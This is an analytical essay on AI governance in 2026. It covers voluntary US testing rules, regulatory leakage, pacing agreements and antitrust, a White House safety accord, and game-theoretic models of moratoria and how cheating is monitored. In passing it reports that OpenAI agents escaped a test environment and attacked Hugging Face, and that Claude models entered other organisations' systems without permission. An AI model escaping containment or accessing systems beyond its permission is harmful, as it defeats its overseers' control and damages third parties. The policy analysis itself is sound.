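The EU published its code of practice about a year before the Commission's power to impose fines began. A gap like this gives companies time to build safeguards and change contracts, which lowers the transition cost. It can also give them an incentive to release models before the deadline. The regulator can reduce this incentive by applying the rule to every model still on sale at the deadline, not only to new ones.

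In the model of developers and adapters, tightening a standard gradually can lower safety before raising it. Suppose the regulator binds only adapters and raises the required safety level from 0 to 1 in five steps of 0.2. The step to 0.2 changes nothing. The step to 0.4 lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.4, because the developer stops contributing. Safety first rises above its original level at the third step, to 0.6. If politics or lobbying stops the process after two steps, the public is worse off than before it began.

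The regulator can avoid the dip by also requiring the developer to reach half the adapter's level at each step. When the adapter's level is 0.2 or 0.4, the developer would still voluntarily contribute 0.25, and safety would stay at 0.5. Safety would then rise to 0.6, 0.8 and 1, with both firms earning more at each step. Regulating both firms from the start therefore seems more important than starting with a high standard.

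Waiting to learn more about the risk is also dangerous. Bova et al. cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments know little about a technology's effects until it is entrenched and very hard to control. A regulator could begin with testing and reporting, which are useful at almost any level of risk, and announce which test results would bring stricter limits. Companies could then prepare before those limits apply.

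### A voluntary rule: the American order of June 2026

The United States has tried a much weaker instrument. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directed officials to design a voluntary framework for testing powerful models before release. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), a developer may ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners.

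An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but Trump delayed signing it after the industry objected, according to PPC Land. The final order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance (Holland & Knight, 2026). It also gives no specifics on safety testing, and the Commerce Department was already running a voluntary testing programme, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

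With no penalty for staying out, *qF* is zero, and a developer will take part only if it gains by doing so. It might gain a reputation for safety or help to prevent stricter laws. Its losses depend on how careful it already is. A company that would have released immediately loses a month of sales, while one that planned a month of testing anyway loses almost nothing. The framework therefore appeals most to companies that were already careful, whose behaviour it changes least.

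PPC Land reports a similar criticism from the consultant Craig McDonogh, who expects companies that already test thoroughly to join and receive the government's endorsement, and less careful companies to decline without consequences. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations is more hopeful about the leading American companies. He thinks they will take part, if only to forestall more invasive regulation. Both could be right, because the government might see nearly every leading American model early and still have no influence over the developers it has most reason to worry about.

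The framework's terms are also confidential. In August 2026, officials presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies at the White House, and the companies agreed to it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration did not plan to publish it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined either condition.

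Smaller developers and makers of open models complained that a few dominant firms were shaping the rules. They feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Some makers of open-weight models did not know whether they could submit a model for testing. These developers have a commercial interest, but their complaint about this uncertainty is fair, because a company cannot prepare for a test without knowing its conditions.

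Companies inside the framework face some of the same uncertainty. Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the government will share its assessments only "as appropriate", that the order sets no deadlines for the government's responses, and that a developer has limited ability to challenge a decision that its model is covered. According to Nolan, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". It is not legally a licensing regime, but a company that depends on government contracts may not feel free to refuse.

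A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well on them, and detailed results could help attackers, so there is good reason to keep both secret. But the government could publish who has to be tested, who decides, how long the decision takes and how to appeal without revealing either. If those terms are secret, outsiders cannot check whether a developer kept to them, so competitors get little of the reassurance they would need to be careful themselves.

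Nolan reports that the developer's own employees would have limited access to the model during the review, which would improve on most company policies. The framework would thus address internal use before release, which many other proposals omit, but because it is voluntary, it would apply only to companies that choose to submit. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would make outside testing compulsory.

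### Developers out of reach

Regulatory leakage occurs when a rule moves a dangerous activity to places or products that the rule does not cover. A developer can move abroad, or its customers can switch to another developer's model.

Suppose that firms within the law create 80 units of risk and firms outside it create 20. A rule cuts the risk from each use of the regulated models, but use that moves outside becomes one and a half times as dangerous as it was before the rule. The table gives the total risk, which was 100 at the start:

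| Share of regulated use that leaves | Rule that halves the risk | Rule that cuts it by 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 60 | 28 |
| 10 percent | 68 | 39 |
| 25 percent | 80 | 56 |
| 50 percent | 100 | 84 |

Either rule is still useful if a quarter of the activity leaves, so some leakage is a poor argument against regulating. Leakage matters more in deciding how strict the rule should be. The stricter rule is safer at any given level of leakage, but it will probably drive more activity away. If 10 percent would leave under the milder rule and 40 percent under the stricter one, the milder rule is better because it has the lower total, 68 compared with about 73.

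The short lag of open-weight models and Hacktron's tests of them as replacements suggest that users could switch to them if rules restricted other models. PPC Land reports that researchers have reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about software weaknesses with open-weight systems. A regulator cannot tell from this evidence what share of use would move. There is much less evidence that developers move abroad to avoid safety rules.

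According to Nolan, the American framework appears not to cover open-weight models, including the releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot that most worry US officials. Covering those Chinese models would not have achieved much, since their developers are very unlikely to submit them to the US government. But leaving out American open-weight models gives developers a reason to avoid review by publishing their weights, which they cannot undo.

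A regulator that cannot bind a foreign developer can still bind the domestic firms that host or adapt its AI model. In the model of developers and adapters, a weak rule on adapters backfires because the developer shares their revenue and cuts its own safety work when adapters have to do more. A developer that gives its weights away and takes no share of revenue has no safety work motivated by that revenue to cut, so the rule cannot backfire in this way. Rules on adapters are therefore more useful for free foreign models than for the closed models that domestic companies sell.

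Neither rule stops an attacker who downloads the weights and runs them privately. The most useful part of the June order against that danger may be its instructions on defence. The order created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of repairs. It also told agencies to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Ferren warns that finding vulnerabilities is often the easy part, and that the government has cut much of the cybersecurity workforce it would need for the rest. A regulator that expects some developers to remain outside its control should therefore budget for repairs as well as inspections.

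## Agreeing on a common limit and checking it

A regulator cannot bind a developer abroad, but its government can negotiate with the developer's government. Companies can also negotiate with each other. In either case, the parties have to agree on what to limit, who must join before the limit takes effect, how to check that members comply, and what to do if one cheats.

A limit on releases is easy to check because releases are public, but members could keep using stronger models internally. A limit on computing power also covers internal work, and inspectors can count chips. But it loosens over time because better software gets more out of the same chips. A limit on the speed of development most directly addresses what makes a race dangerous, but members would have to show each other how much of their computing power goes into research.

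*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines what would keep an agreement between two countries stable. Its example is Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI matched the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power and train models only in data centres that inspectors had audited. Governments are far from such an agreement, but in 2026 people in the industry began to ask for steps towards one.

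### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* gives two reasons for his timing. AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and in July about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment. Hundreds of them then attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

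Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators such as METR would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic promised to allow this whether or not other companies did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on checkpoints. A model with a given dangerous ability would have to pass specific safety tests before its developer continued. The companies might also limit computing power for training, or the use of AI to improve AI. Third, governments would extend the arrangement to countries that are not democracies, with international inspections.

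Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Endorsing different versions committed them to little, since none of them had agreed to a particular limit.

In November, in the second part of the essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators on site. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

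Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would write rules to suit themselves. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for a regulatory "moat". The worry is reasonable where a rule requires paperwork that only large firms can afford. It is a much weaker objection to the waiting period, which would slow the companies with the strongest models and let others catch up.

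### When slowing down together is illegal

Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver because competitors in the United States may not be free to agree on a slower pace. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A classic example is an output restriction, in which competitors agree to produce less, and a court could treat a joint slowdown as one.

A court would either condemn such an agreement without considering its possible benefits (the "per se" standard) or weigh its benefits to competition against its harms (the "rule of reason"). Holland & Knight's lawyers think that if a court saw a slowdown as a bare restriction on output, it would probably condemn the agreement even if the safety argument were compelling.

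*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) compares four versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In each version, when a developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, that developer pauses, other developers pause similar work, and they all resume once they have met safety thresholds. The last column adds what a rival could rely on.

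| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk | What a rival can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | each developer decides alone, under public pressure | little | almost nothing |
| Pausing agreement | developers sign a contract to pause together | considerable, probably per se | a contract, if it survives in court |
| Shared auditor | each developer promises the same auditor to pause if anyone's model fails | uncertain | the auditor's reports and separate promises |
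| Legal requirement | a law tells developers when to pause | none for obeying it | the law and its penalties |

Of the three versions without a law, the one with the least legal risk for a company gives its rivals the least assurance. Han and colleagues suggested contracts as a way to punish companies that break a pledge, but a contract between competitors to slow down carries the most antitrust risk of these designs. With a shared auditor, a company could at least argue that courts should apply the rule of reason, particularly if the auditor were independent and the tests left no room for discretion.

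Companies can reduce the antitrust risk by choosing what to agree on. Holland & Knight contrasts a joint promise to slow down with a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer, but it doesn't slow development. Placing evaluators inside each company requires no agreement between competitors. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research and standard-setting, but only partial protection to agreements on pacing.

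Companies that agree on a common limit could be sued. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already sued over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. Felstead explains that a company that truly decides alone has made no agreement that a court could punish, even if its competitors do the same. For companies that do coordinate, an assurance from federal officials would not be enough, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue. A statute would be safer for companies. It would also be better for the public if it specified the limit, because companies that write their own slowdown could use it to save money or keep out competitors.

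### The White House accord

The government did not pass such a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The accord describes four layers of control:

1. Controls inside the company monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
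2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The reference to models breaking into systems followed incidents at three of the signatories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents during testing.

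The accord sets no limit on speed, computing power or release. It also has no penalties and no supervising agency, as Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

Even some American companies have not joined. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. No Chinese developer signed either.

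The signatories will meet regularly to set standards, and according to the text, it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. Crowell & Moring reports that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes many of the same principles. The FTC is already investigating AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and it might also take an interest in a company that promised an audit and never arranged one.

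### What the accord's audits can achieve

An outside auditor can find faults that outsiders might not otherwise see, such as a monitoring system that doesn't work or a problem that staff reported and nobody fixed. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies how to test. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits. The accord also does not require companies to publish the results, and a developer deciding whether to trust a rival would learn little from an audit it could not read.

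Judging by Gan's model of three racing labs, audits might not slow the race even if they made companies do much more safety work. The table gives the model's results at three levels of required safety spending. Assuming a spending requirement is generous to the accord, which doesn't set one.

| Share spent on safety | Share that racing labs spend on research | Risk of catastrophe if labs race | Risk if a common rule also sets their speed |
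|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent | 5.8 percent |
| 10 percent | 58.9 percent | 67.5 percent | 5.0 percent |
| 25 percent | 75 percent | 53.6 percent | 4.1 percent |

Safer development gives each lab a reason to go faster, because speeding up now adds less danger. Under the model's formulas, the risk would be about 46 percent if labs spent 25 percent on safety but kept research at 50 percent. Speeding up cancels about a quarter of the benefit. The gap between 46 percent and 4 percent exists because the labs were already racing and the audits do not stop them.

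The result depends on the model's high starting risk and on the assumption that labs spend nothing on safety beyond what the rule requires. A company whose audit revealed a frightening fault might slow down on its own, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But a company that learns from an audit how dangerous its model is would still be rewarded for finishing first, so an audit seems a poor substitute for a limit on speed.

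### When a moratorium would suit both countries

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. It uses the model to challenge a common doubt that governments would ever accept such a limit, which rests on the argument that each would gain by racing while the other held back.

If the winner's superintelligence stays under control, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. At *W* = 1, the loser gets nothing. If the winner raced, its superintelligence has a 15 percent chance of escaping control, in which case both states lose *C*. A pausing state's superintelligence carries no such risk, but pausing makes the state less likely to win. The higher the technological uncertainty, σ, the less racing improves a state's chances of winning.

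Suppose the two states are equally capable, *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each wins half the time, so pausing is worth 0.5. If one races against a pausing rival, it wins 82 percent of the time, and racing is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), or about 0.70 − 0.12*C*.

Pausing is then better when *C* is above about 1.6, so a catastrophe needs to be only about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good for joint restraint to be an equilibrium.

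Pausing is much less attractive when the rival races. The pausing state's chance of winning falls from 50 to 18 percent, and because the racing rival will probably win, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15 to about 12 percent. Pausing alone is worthwhile only when *C* is above about 8.9. When *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of trust.

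Unequal states can face a different problem. Suppose one state would win 90 percent of the time if both made the same choice. If *C* is between about 1 and 3.7, the stronger state pauses in the model even though the weaker one races. The weaker state races because the stronger state's caution improves its chance of winning.

The table shows how much these results depend on the assumptions. It applies the formulas to the case of equal states again, changing one assumption at a time.

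| Assumption | *C* needed for both to pause | *C* needed to pause against a racing rival |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser keeps 30 percent of the value | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| σ is twice as high | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5 percent risk, not 15 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| A moratorium stops all development | 2.3 to 5.7 | no value is enough |

In the fourth row, the threshold falls from 8.9 to 5.2, even though lower risk should make a lone pause harder to justify. This happens because the model uses one number for both danger and speed, so lowering the danger also lowers the advantage of racing. Real developers, however, may be able to gain a lot of speed with only a little more danger.

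The last row changes more if we assume that a pausing state builds nothing. In the model, a state that pauses can still build superintelligence and win, so its "moratorium" is actually slow and perfectly safe development. If pausing meant building nothing, a state that raced alone would win for certain, and racing would be worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. For both states to keep the moratorium, *C* would have to be above 2.3 if they valued the status quo as highly as an even chance of winning, or above 5.7 if they valued it no more than losing. Stopping while the rival raced would not reduce the danger, so no value of *C* would make it worthwhile.

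A government that took the possibility of human extinction seriously would probably put *C* far above 5.7, so the central argument still holds after this change. But even a very high *C* would no longer be enough to make equal states pause if they did not trust each other. Each would need evidence about what the other was doing.

The argument also depends on what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues think perceptions of the danger are rising, and cite expert statements, the founding of government safety institutes and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe. (Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a prohibition.) But public concern has grown faster than any government's willingness to stop development. Most of the evidence they cite dates from 2023 to 2025, and the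 US administration has since repeatedly rejected sweeping legislation, as Baker Botts notes.

### How long a country can pause alone

A leading country that doubts its rival could pause temporarily and see how the rival responds. *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates how long the leader could pause before the rival catches up. In its scenario, the rival is six months behind and makes most of its progress by learning from the leader. When the leader pauses, the rival slows down as it gets closer because it has less left to learn.

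For example, suppose the follower is 30 points behind and initially gains 5 points a month, 1 from its own research and 4 from copying. Catching up takes about 12 months, rather than the six it would take at that speed, because copying falls in proportion to the gap. Once the gap is 15 points, copying adds only 2 points a month. Gan's full calculation also gives a limit of about 12 months.

Using those 12 months for safety research reduces the combined risk from both countries from 80 to 29 percent. If both countries pause for 12 months, the risk is 27 percent, which is only slightly lower. The advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer. A 24-month pause reduces the risk to 7 percent, and a 36-month pause reduces it to 2.3 percent.

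All these figures assume that the danger ends everywhere when the first country finishes, perhaps because its AI can defend against the other's. If the second country's work stays dangerous until it finishes too, the lone pause leaves a 94 percent risk and the 24-month joint pause leaves 79 percent. If the follower's safety research were as productive as the leader's, the risk after a lone pause would fall from 94 to 62 percent.

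A rule that binds only domestic labs has the same problem as a lone pause. The common rule in Gan's model of racing labs, which cut research to 0.06 percent of computing power, would let a foreign follower overtake after about 13.6 months. Allowing for the follower, the best fixed share for research is 2.5 percent, which results in a risk of 57 percent. A ceiling on monthly risk does even worse, raising total risk from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader most when its models are already very dangerous, which gives the follower time to build equally dangerous ones.

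A country can pause longer if it makes its work harder to copy. Halving the rate of copying extends the maximum pause from 12 to 15.2 months, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter extends it only to 13.5 months.

### Why a joint pause gets harder to keep

During a joint pause both countries stop improving their AI, but in Gan's model they keep acquiring chips, and computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating two years into the pause is as far behind as it was on the first day, but it has far more computing power, so it needs 5.7 months to catch up instead of 12. The leader therefore has less time to discover the cheating and respond.

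Gan's example gives each country these payoffs, before the expense of monitoring:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It cheats and nobody responds in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other cheats | 0.6 |

If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own work and both countries get 1. Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would reveal a cheat, and *w* the number of months a cheat needs. The chance that monitoring misses it for the whole period is *e*^(−*mw*). Pausing is at least as good as cheating when

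2.5 ≥ 1 + 2.2*e*^(−*mw*),

which requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. This amounts to a 32 percent chance of catching the cheat in time.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither will accept a loss greater than 1.5, the difference between pausing together and racing, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The agreement therefore works only while a cheating country needs at least about 6.9 months (0.383/0.0556).

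| Month of the pause | Months a cheat needs | Monitoring each country must pay for | Can the pause continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | no |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile after month 18.9. If monitoring is half as expensive, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when the planned restart at month 36 is too close for cheating to succeed. If monitoring is twice as expensive, the pause cannot begin. A leader that needs two months to restart its work can keep the agreement going only until month 10.9. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research, and checking that it does, extends cooperation to month 25.5, because a safer joint pause is worth more to both.

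A follower that had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind would need only 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at the original price. This matters for companies too, because the leading American developers are much closer to each other than the leader and follower in this model.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The example also uses milder risks than the rest of the paper. With the 80 percent risk from racing used elsewhere in the paper, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to respond would not be believable. The agreement would hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. With a 25 percent risk at full speed, the agreement would fail almost immediately, because the countries would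 have less to gain from cooperating.

The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the leader during a 36-month pause, but the leader would restart with its larger computing capacity and still finish first. If the goal is to finish first, the follower gains little by cheating.

Making cheating unattractive is a low standard, however. With the minimum monitoring needed to meet it, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take monitoring worth about 5.2 to each country, more than three times what either would accept. A cautious partner would still want the 10 percent standard, because a government might cheat if it misjudged the odds or valued a lead more than the model assumes.

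The window shrinks because computing power keeps growing, so the most direct remedy would be to limit chips as well as research. Better software could still shorten the window, but more slowly. The countries could also agree to shorter pauses. In this model, a pause of slightly less than 12 months would end before a cheating follower could catch up, even if nobody noticed the cheating. Inspectors would have to confirm that the gap was unchanged before each renewal, and a second pause starting at month 12 could last only about 8.6 months. The leader could also cheat, so the follower would need its own protection. Plan A's five-year pause would need ever shorter renewals or a limit on chips that both countries could check.
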